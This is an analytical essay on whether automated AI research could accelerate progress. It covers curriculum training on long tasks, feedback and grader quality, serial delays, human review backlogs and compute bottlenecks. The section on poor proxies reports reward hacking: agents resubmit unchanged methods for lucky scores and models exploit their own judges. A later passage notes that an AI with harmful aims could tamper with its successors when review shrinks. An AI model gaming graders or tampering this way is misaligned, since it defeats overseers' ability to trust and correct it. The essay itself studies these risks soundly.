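A model can also learn short tasks first and build up to long ones. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested this in *h1* by joining school mathematics problems into chains, so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They rewarded the model only for the final answer. The model solved 83% of single problems, so it should have solved 57% of three-problem chains if errors were independent, but it solved only 20%. Long chains evidently require extra skills, such as keeping track of earlier results.

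Raising the length of the training chains one problem at a time increased the model's accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.6% to 9.8%. Practice at each length made success at the next length common enough to learn from, and accuracy had already reached 9.2% after training on four-problem chains. Training only on five-problem chains brought no improvement on long chains, because the model almost never succeeded and so had little to learn from. Training only on single problems didn't help with long chains either.

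Motwani and colleagues also argue mathematically that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with task length if training starts with full-length tasks, but only polynomially if it starts with short ones. Starting with short tasks addresses the problem of rare success well, but it does less to reduce the compute needed for each attempt, because the model still has to practise the long tasks eventually.

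Liu and colleagues used a similar approach on much longer tasks. They first trained their model to imitate attempts by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cutting the long records into overlapping pieces that fit into its memory. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, increasing the time limit in stages. Another AI model graded whatever the agent had finished when time ran out.

| Stage of training | Score on PaperBench |
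|---|---|
| Before training on long tasks | 38.6 |
| After imitating a stronger model | 55.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, for comparison | 69.8 |

Imitating a stronger model produced 72% of the gain. A frontier laboratory has no stronger model to imitate, so it would have to rely on records of human work or on its own model's rare successes. The reinforcement learning stage, which added 6.7 points, is better evidence of what such a laboratory could do.

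Longer training examples can help a model on some tasks and hurt it on others. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), doubling the length of the examples made a model more persistent, which helped when it had to recover from errors. But on an easy text-editor task, it succeeded in three of eight attempts instead of five, and its runs took nearly twice as many steps. On another easy task, it often wrote a working program, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting flaw.

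*Elastic Horizon* (2026) found that a fixed limit of 50 steps helped on a benchmark of complex tasks across several apps but made training unstable on another. Adjusting the limit during training improved results on both and used up to 25% fewer tokens at the peak. *Long-MDR* (2026) likewise raises the limit to 75 rounds of tool use only as the model becomes able to use the extra rounds.

#### What the growth in horizons adds

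Time horizons have kept growing since Ord's article, so scarce feedback has clearly not stopped progress.

Reinforcement learning could still make progress expensive. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimated that it typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute. Laboratories could afford large increases in reinforcement learning compute because they started from very little, but he expects further increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the estimate rests on little data and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast.

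Ord guesses that a task that takes a person an hour and a half uses a million tokens. If token use rises in proportion to human time, a month-long task of 167 hours would use roughly 110 million. Ten thousand attempts would then use 1.1 trillion tokens, about a tenth of his estimate of GPT-4's pretraining data. Generating a token costs more than reading one, but a large laboratory could probably pay for it. The time each attempt takes and the supply of month-long tasks with reliable graders seem to be harder limits.

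Ord's prediction about breadth has held up better than a prediction of a stall would have. Agents now complete the kind of long task that METR can score automatically, but they are still weaker at judgement. Reinforcement learning may not be the only reason, because judgement is also hard to test.

### Where feedback comes from

Automatic checks, such as software tests and proof checkers, provide the cheapest feedback. Chen and colleagues rank feedback by reliability, from formal proof checkers down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that self-improvement is strongest where the feedback is most reliable. Developers of systems that revise their own answers have mostly stopped relying on the model's criticism alone, which often failed to correct its reasoning and sometimes made answers worse.

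Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) write in *SWE-rebench V2* that a scarcity of large task collections with reliable tests limits the training of software agents. They built an automatic pipeline that extracts tasks from real software projects. The number of tasks is becoming less of a constraint. In *Scaling Agentic RL*, the AI company Prime Intellect counts more than 365,000 environments, of which about 199,000 are for software engineering. An engineer who spent a week building each environment by hand would need about 7,300 years to build them all.

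Simulated environments and AI graders extend training to work that no simple test can check. An AI grader can follow a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain, but it is hard to know what belongs on the list. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued that checking whether a program passes its tests is much easier than grading whether code will be easy to maintain or whether an agent has understood a vague request. They predicted that a lack of realistic environments would soon hold back reinforcement learning. All three work at Mechanize, which sells such environments, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

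Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds environments for training AI models, described the same bottleneck in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. To train models against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, but few are available to hire. He warned that building environments too quickly produces "slop".

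Some people expect a large jump in ability once companies get good RL environments, but *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* is sceptical. The prediction is hard for outsiders to test because companies don't publish their environments, and its supporters can always blame disappointing results on poor environments.

Real-world results are the most trustworthy feedback and usually the slowest. Examples include whether users keep a product, whether a drug works in patients, and whether a company makes money. AI research gets this kind of feedback when a new model goes into daily use.

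### Whether real-world feedback can be replaced

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automated AI research can't produce AI that is superhuman at everything unless companies deploy their models widely. He starts from the claim that models become good at what they practise. For coding, the internet contains the work itself, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. A model can write well about the board game Dominion, for example, and still play it badly.

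Reed accepts that better learning algorithms could get more from each example, but no algorithm can learn from examples that don't exist. He also doubts that companies can simulate the missing examples, because a company that doesn't understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is accurate. Markets pose a deeper problem, since no amount of computing would reveal what customers want before they choose between real products.

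The process may also be hard to speed up. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, a company would need months of recordings to begin learning from them. Reed also said that the first attempt would fail and that improving the method would take more time.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagrees. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, so efficient learning is possible. Davidson expects automated researchers to find an algorithm that learns about as efficiently as people do, mostly by practising in digital environments. If the algorithm could learn law, games and drug discovery quickly, it would probably manage unfamiliar physical work too, and a small amount of real-world data would be enough to confirm this.

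Today's models need far more data than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Making models larger would not close the gap. He calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data for the same performance. Davidson's case therefore depends on a new kind of learning algorithm. Human learning proves that one is possible, but doesn't show how soon anyone will find it.

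Reed objects that researchers can't tell which learning algorithm is better without a diverse set of real problems. This seems too strong, because a laboratory could keep several programming languages, games and scientific fields out of a model's training and then measure how quickly it learns them. This test would show whether an algorithm learns unfamiliar digital skills efficiently, but not whether it could handle work with customers or in factories.

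The argument also applies less to AI research than to the rest of the economy. A laboratory already has the chips, the researchers and many of the users that AI research needs for feedback. Every working session between a researcher and an agent leaves a record of a real decision. Reed replies that research also depends on skills that nobody has written down, such as taste and running enormous computing clusters. Session records could capture some of these skills, but they can't show how the rejected ideas would have turned out.

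Patel points out that inefficient learning matters little for common tasks, because a company trains a model once and can use the skill in billions of sessions. That applies to writing code and running standard experiments, but much less to a decision about a new research direction, which may come up only once.

### Progress in data

If models improve mainly through better practice material, the standard account of AI progress needs revising. Forecasters usually divide progress into compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything compute doesn't explain. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer because it includes better data.

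In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2, despite having almost the same design. He attributes the improvement almost entirely to larger and better-targeted datasets, and proposes testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a small version of that test, covering publicly known methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 you get by multiplying the two, so each adds less to the other than its separate figure suggests.

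The test models were tiny, and small models gain more from carefully chosen data. Some design improvements also help only at large scale, or make training at that scale possible. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that such scale-dependent innovations account for most of the gain in pretraining efficiency over the past decade. Tests on small models can't detect them, so data may explain most of the progress at small scale and much less at the frontier. Neither study measures reinforcement learning, where good tasks are scarcest.

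If data and environments drive much of the progress, the pace of automated research could depend on who can build them. As long as human experts have to write the tasks, faster coding agents will soon run out of useful practice. Companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer, compared with tens of billions on compute.

AI systems have started to do this work. Mechanize has partly automated the creation of its tasks, and its engineers spend most of their time prompting coding agents. Liu and colleagues went further and built an automatic system that produced thousands of training tasks. One agent collected papers from leading AI conferences, and another read each paper and its code, then wrote a rubric for grading attempts to reproduce it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like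 things automated researchers could find by training models on different data and comparing the results.

These methods work best where an answer already exists, such as in a published paper, because the grading agent can compare attempts with it. Open research questions have no such answer. If AI systems could build good environments for open questions too, the supply of practice would be limited by compute and the time that attempts take, rather than by human expertise. Nobody has yet shown this for research that lasts weeks.

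### When the score is a poor proxy

An agent can sometimes raise its score by exploiting a weakness in the grader rather than doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The agents in Anthropic's August experiment did this when they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

Submitting the same method several times and keeping the best score inflates the result because scores are noisy. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five identical submissions will average 2.3 points above the method's true score. A laboratory that used this best score as a training reward would teach its model to resubmit the same method.

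Cheating becomes a bigger problem when honest success is rare. Suppose an agent earns reward through an exploit in one attempt in a hundred. If it also solves half of its tasks honestly, about one in 51 rewarded attempts is a cheat. If it solves only one in a thousand honestly, about ten in eleven are, and training mostly strengthens the exploit. Long tasks are therefore more vulnerable, because agents solve them honestly less often, even when their graders are no worse.

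Liu and colleagues guarded against this by blocking access to the official code for each paper. They also used different AI graders for training and the final test, partly so that the model couldn't learn the final grader's weaknesses. Using the same model as both student and grader is riskier. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on their own judgements learn to exploit the judge.

A score can also mislead when nobody cheats. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. An agent trained on those grades would get full marks for many changes that maintainers would not accept.

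Research on AI models has many goals that a single score leaves out. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that agents are good at improving one measure, while the best researchers improve many at once. Most of the work in the later stages of training goes into gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. If agents also write the environments and graders, a mistake in a grader can carry over into the next model, which may then build environments with the same mistake. People can check samples of the work, but checking a week-long project properly may take days.

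## Delays that more researchers cannot remove

Some steps in AI research have to happen in order. A team can't analyse a training run before it finishes, and can't build on the result before analysing it. The time such a sequence takes is called serial time, and extra agents working in parallel don't shorten it.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers work on it, the factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times.

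### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, the limit that unaccelerated steps place on a whole process, goes back to a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl, according to the blog post *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*. In its general form, the overall gain is

S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

where p is the share of the time that speeds up and s is the factor by which it does so.

In a hypothetical 20-day research cycle, coding and analysis take 8 days, waiting for runs takes 9 and human review takes 3. Agents speed up only the coding and analysis.

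| Speed-up of coding and analysis | Coding and analysis | Waiting and review | Whole cycle | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 days | 12 days | 20 days | 1.0× |
| 2× | 4 days | 12 days | 16 days | 1.25× |
| 20× | 0.4 days | 12 days | 12.4 days | 1.6× |
| Unlimited | 0 days | 12 days | 12 days | 1.7× |

Doubling the speed of coding saves four days. Making it ten times faster again saves another 3.6 days, and infinitely fast agents would save only 0.4 days more. After the first two speed-ups, the cycle takes 12.4 days, and shorter runs matter far more than faster coding. Halving the nine days of waiting would cut this cycle by 36%, compared with 23% for the original cycle.

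The law limits how quickly one result can build on another, but not how many results a laboratory gets. With enough chips, ten teams could each finish a cycle in 12.4 days, but a chain of ten experiments, each based on the one before, would still take 124 days. A laboratory can shorten the chain if its agents choose better experiments and so need fewer. It can also overlap stages, for example by writing code for several possible next steps while a run is in progress.

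### Training runs

The main training run is probably the longest of these waits. Such runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, found no direct evidence of how much these slow processes could hold back progress.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the length of frontier training runs had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop around 2027, when runs reach about nine months. A longer run does more computing, but to finish by the same date it must start earlier, with older methods and older chips. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful computing in a run of length T is proportional to

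T × e^(−gT)

which is greatest when T equals 1/g. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing a dollar buys improves by a factor of 1.35. This makes g about 1.4 a year and the best length 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's own central estimate.

The formula also suggests that faster research would lead to shorter training runs. If algorithms improved at ten times today's rate, the best length would fall to about a month. A laboratory that trained for longer would finish with a model built on outdated methods.

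#### Retraining from scratch

Tom Davidson's organisation, Forethought, published *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as a rough research note. The note assumes that AI systems do all AI research and that only software improves. It tentatively concludes that having to train each new model from scratch would slow the rapid acceleration of AI progress but not prevent it.

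Forethought's central estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before software progress runs twice as fast. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, the laboratory must also halve its training time. It can do this by using a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model on half the compute, instead of training a better one. The laboratory therefore needs six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining would have a much larger effect if one doubling were otherwise enough, because the laboratory would then need two.

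A simple spreadsheet model gave longer delays. It starts with software improving about ten times as fast as it does today and calculates how long software takes to become infinitely good. Real progress would reach some limit before then, so the comparison between columns is more useful than the dates.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
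|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The 20% estimate assumes laboratories gradually shorten their runs as research speeds up, whereas the last column assumes automation arrives suddenly, while runs still take 100 days. Retraining therefore matters most if full automation comes as a surprise.

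The spreadsheet doesn't isolate the effect of waiting, because retraining also uses half the compute that would otherwise go to research. That alone lengthens the first doubling of cumulative research from about 30 days to 60. In the model, the laboratory can also keep training the same system as methods improve. Training from scratch each time would probably take longer.

Laboratories have three ways to reduce the delay:

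- **Shorter runs.** They can use efficiency gains to save time, provided they can spread the training over enough chips.
- **Updating existing models.** They can continue training a model they already have.
- **Improvements after training.** Better prompts, tools and fine-tuning can improve a finished model, and more efficient software can run more copies of it.

The last of these has the best historical support. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which single improvements made after pretraining often helped as much in particular domains as increasing training compute more than fivefold. Chan and colleagues point out that it is unclear how much further such gains can go.

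Recent releases also show that progress doesn't have to wait for one training run after another. Claude Opus 4.6 came out three months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated time horizon was more than twice as long. Since a main training run can take three months, Anthropic had probably either started a new run before it released Opus 4.5 or got much of the gain by updating an existing model.

### Results that come late

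Some improvements help only at large scale, as MIT FutureTech found for pretraining. If a laboratory can test an idea only in its main run, it may get one result every few months. More agents can suggest more ideas for that run, but they can't speed up the result. Better predictions from small experiments would help, and Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales.

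Other results appear only after a model is released. Interconnects describes a long-standing gap between models that are more accurate on paper and models that users find more productive. A laboratory can measure prediction error during training, but it can't know whether the model improves people's work until they have used it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the companion essay on the shadow evaluations, argue that deployment sets the pace of AI progress because developers learn how a system fails by putting it to real work. They then fix the failures and try it on harder work. People and organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, so faster laboratory research would not speed up this cycle by the same amount.

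Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* replies, much as Davidson did to Reed, that a good learning algorithm would need little real-world practice, because learning algorithms often transfer to new areas. The same algorithm mastered both chess and Go, and the transformer, a model design made for text, also works for sound and images. Developers would still have to check that a new algorithm works, though, and some checks take a fixed amount of time, such as finding out whether a program is still easy to maintain after a year.

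This argument, like Reed's, applies less to AI research, because a laboratory can test a new model on its own staff. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore leave AI much better at improving AI than at most other work, without slowing AI research much.

### Human review

People can also become the slowest step when agents produce work faster than anyone can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer merged per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

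The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only a 1.46-fold increase to AI. They compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted the tools, and adjusted for changes that affected the whole company in the same month. The size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it.

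The total number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer's load doubled, and the nature of review changed.

| Share of code changes with | Before the rise | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes, because the total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes before the rise, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Careful review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers, and much more slowly than the code.

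If reviewers can check 150 changes a month and developers submit 310, the backlog grows by 160 every month. To stop this, the organisation has to slow developers down, add reviewers, check less carefully or let software do more of the checking. This company mostly chose the last two options. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging.

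AI review doesn't necessarily lighten human reviewers' workload. In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. Evidence on the effort per change is mixed. He et al. found no increase in review rounds for AI-written code, whereas *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more.

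#### What a laboratory loses without review

Dropping the three-day human review would shorten the hypothetical research cycle from 12.4 days to 9.4. Those three days made up 15% of the cycle before agents sped up the coding, and they make up 24% now. The incentive to skip review therefore grows as the other steps get faster.

At the software company, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, so quality didn't collapse. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. Anthropic's automated reviewer would also have missed about two-thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

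People also learn how a system works by reviewing its code and experiments. If they stop, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to step in when something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues add that an AI system with harmful aims could tamper with the development of its successors, and people would have fewer chances to notice.

The study covers a business software company, and code is easier to review than research. A code reviewer can check whether a program does what its author intended, but someone reviewing an AI experiment may also have to judge whether it answers the right question. A laboratory could therefore run short of human judgement sooner than the software company did, even if it has better tools for checking code.

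### Chips and data centres

Chips and data centres take years to design and build, so a laboratory that needs more of them waits much longer than one that can improve its software. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Simple extrapolation puts a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

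These lead times mainly affect a company's total compute, so the company can still enlarge its biggest training runs for a while by giving them a larger share. Whether AI progress could accelerate without more chips depends partly on how much compute the experiments need.

### How a delay changes the loop

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay between an improvement in AI and its return as more productive research. His main quantity resembles the number of further fissions in Yudkowsky's chain reaction:

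R = χa / σ

Here, a measures how strongly a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that effect that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow over successive development cycles when R is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

The delay, τ, enters through an equation for a small lead, ξ, over the path that progress would otherwise have taken:

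dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vχa ξ(t − τ)

where v is the current speed of progress. The first term reduces the lead because further progress is harder. The second adds the benefit of the lead that existed τ earlier. At the threshold the lead stays constant, so its size τ ago is the same as its size now, and the two terms cancel when χa equals σ. The threshold is therefore R = 1 whatever the delay.

Because of the delay, the lead can grow at most R-fold in each period of length τ, however quickly the laboratory works. The table gives the shortest possible time for it to grow tenfold.

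| R | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months | Delay of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.2 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
| 3 | 0.5 years | 1.0 years | 2.1 years |

Burtsev assumes a delay of six months in his main scenarios, and he says that there are no direct estimates of a or of the rate at which progress gets harder. The formula is still useful for judging deliberate waits. If R is 1.5 and the whole wait is added to a six-month delay, Anthropic's two-week wait would lengthen the shortest time for tenfold growth from 2.8 years to 3.1, and a 90-day wait, the longest that Amodei proposed, would lengthen it to 4.2.

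Progress can still be fast despite a delay. In the most extreme of Burtsev's scenarios, the time between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI falls from 72 years to less than six months, even with the six-month delay. The scenario starts with a very strong feedback effect and isn't a forecast.

Laboratories can also speed each other up. Suppose a small improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 times as much further improvement there and 0.4 times as much at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, but together they have an R of 1.1. Slow copying between them would delay growth but would not change R.

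### When a delay becomes a limit

In Burtsev's model, amplification ends when the difficulty of making progress grows faster than AI research improves. As a field approaches the limits of its current methods, σ rises and R falls below 1. Progress can continue after that, but each improvement contributes less to the next. A new method could raise R again.

Human review can act as either a delay or a limit. If reviewers approve a good idea two months late, τ gets longer. If the queue is so long that the idea never reaches the next model, χ falls, which lowers R. A laboratory with enough abandoned work could drop below the threshold even though its agents keep getting better.

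A fixed delay can also stop acceleration without stopping progress. In the invented cycle, 12 days of waiting and review would allow at most 30 consecutive cycles a year, compared with 18 at the start. Once the laboratory reached 30, it could speed up only by learning more from each cycle or by shortening the 12 days. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds a similar limit for tasks that only people can do. If these tasks' share of the work shrinks too slowly, people become the limiting factor and growth slows.

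Trammell applies this reasoning to the number of researchers, arguing that standard growth models wrongly assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. In his model, a laboratory also needs ways to divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. If these improve at least as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, the acceleration comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it rise indefinitely.

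New copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records, without the years of training that human researchers need. But they also tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Interconnects likewise predicts more repetition as laboratories add agents and compute.

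Researchers have barely measured how much parallel work AI research can absorb. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would show how many can usefully work on the problem at once. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that number can rise.

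## Whether compute for experiments sets the limit

Agents working in parallel all need chips to test their ideas, so compute could limit progress even if agents did all the research.

### Where the research compute goes

AI developers use most of their research compute for work other than training the models they release. Drawing on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors, Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 the company spent about $1.8 billion on compute to run models for users and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. About $500 million of the research and development total went to final training runs, which produce the versions a company releases. The other 90% paid for trial runs, synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

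The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a cost of $130 million and the high ones give $1.2 billion. But even the high estimate is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared that spending with the estimated cost of the two companies' models.

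| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, which could have been between $5 million and $51 million. A company behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

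These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. Chips sit idle between trial runs, after crashes and while researchers look for bugs. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

OpenAI's compute has also grown quickly. Its research and development spending rose to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. For 2026 it has committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. In August 2026 the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but each experimenter also had more chips to use, so it is hard to tell how much agents contributed to the increase.

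### Agents and experiments on the same chips

A laboratory with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running more agents and running more experiments.

OpenAI's records show how quickly chips can move from one use to another. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Reinforcement learning on other models grew by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. Researchers had other experiments ready to run, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

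Agents are using more compute. The median OpenAI researcher used about $50 of inference a day at customer prices in April and $150 in June, according to a chart in OpenAI's report reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). By mid-August the median was more than $600 a day, and the top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000.

No developer has published the share of its research compute that goes to running agents, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). A rough calculation suggests that the share is still small at OpenAI. At customer prices, the compute its agents used in September would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay. If that pay came to $2 billion a year, which is only a guess, the agents would use $4 billion of compute a year, or 8% of the $50 billion. But if their use quadrupled again,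 as it did between June and August, they would need about a third of the $50 billion.

Making agents more capable doesn't by itself remove this conflict. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* presents a model in which agents that learn new kinds of research task add no labour, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. In the model, the supply of labour grows only when each chip can do more work. The model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't be used to judge whether the need for experiments would slow progress.

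### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often use a "constant elasticity of substitution" function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research it is

F = [aE^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

where F is effective research effort, E is experimental compute and L is cognitive labour, meaning the thinking that people and agents do. The weight a lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of compute. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other.

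The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), is the percentage by which a company changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If r is below zero, the elasticity is below 1 and the scarcer input limits the result. If r is above zero, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

Suppose E and L both start at 1 and a is 0.5, so F also starts at 1. The laboratory then gets 100 times as much cognitive labour but no more chips, so L rises to 100 and E stays at 1. With r at −0.4, L^r is 0.158 and E^r is 1, and their average is 0.579. Raising this to the power 1/r, or −2.5, gives an F of 3.9. Even with unlimited labour, F could not exceed 5.7, because L^r can only fall to zero, and 0.5^(−2.5) is 5.7.

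| Cognitive labour | r = −0.4 (elasticity 0.71) | r = −0.2 (elasticity 0.83) | r = 0 (elasticity 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 times | 5.3 | 15 | 100 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

A tenfold increase in labour gives similar results in all three columns. The results differ greatly only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more, so we may learn little from today's agents about what much larger numbers of them could do.

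The ceiling also depends on a, which equals compute's share of research spending at the starting point if the company divides its budget efficiently. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated this share from OpenAI's 2024 budget. OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute was 59% of the total. They got about 75% when they counted only research staff, included those employees' equity and used a broader measure of research compute, and they settled on two-thirds.

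Raising a to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 when r is −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 when r is −0.2. When r is zero there is still no ceiling, but a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 4.6 instead of 10. A dispute about r alone therefore leaves out the value of a, which matters almost as much.

The formula also implies how a laboratory should divide its chips. Suppose agents do all the cognitive work, the value of a is 0.5, and a laboratory splits its chips evenly between agents and experiments. Each chip then becomes 100 times as productive at running agents. If r is −0.4, the laboratory should cut the agents' share of chips to 21% and run more experiments. This multiplies research effort by 4.9, compared with 3.9 under the even split. If r is zero, it should keep the even split, and if r is 0.4, it should give agents 96% of the chips.

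A record of how laboratories divide their chips as agents improve would therefore be useful evidence about r. The recent growth in the use of agents isn't enough evidence, because it started from almost nothing and agents have only just become good enough to replace much human work.

### What four laboratories' spending can show

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity for AI research. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. Under this assumption, if a company buys much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the two are good substitutes.

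In the first version of the estimate, the compute input is the amount of computing used for research. The elasticity was 2.58, which corresponds to an r of about 0.61. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in cognitive labour would raise research effort about 35-fold, and adding more labour would keep raising it without limit.

The second version replaces the amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

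The two versions give different results because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. If wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest training run grows a hundredfold, then relative to a researcher's wage, a calculation becomes 20 times cheaper but a frontier experiment becomes five times as expensive. A company that then spends a larger share of its budget on compute could be replacing people with a cheaper input, or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

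Neither result is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, which is the input the second version is meant to study. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

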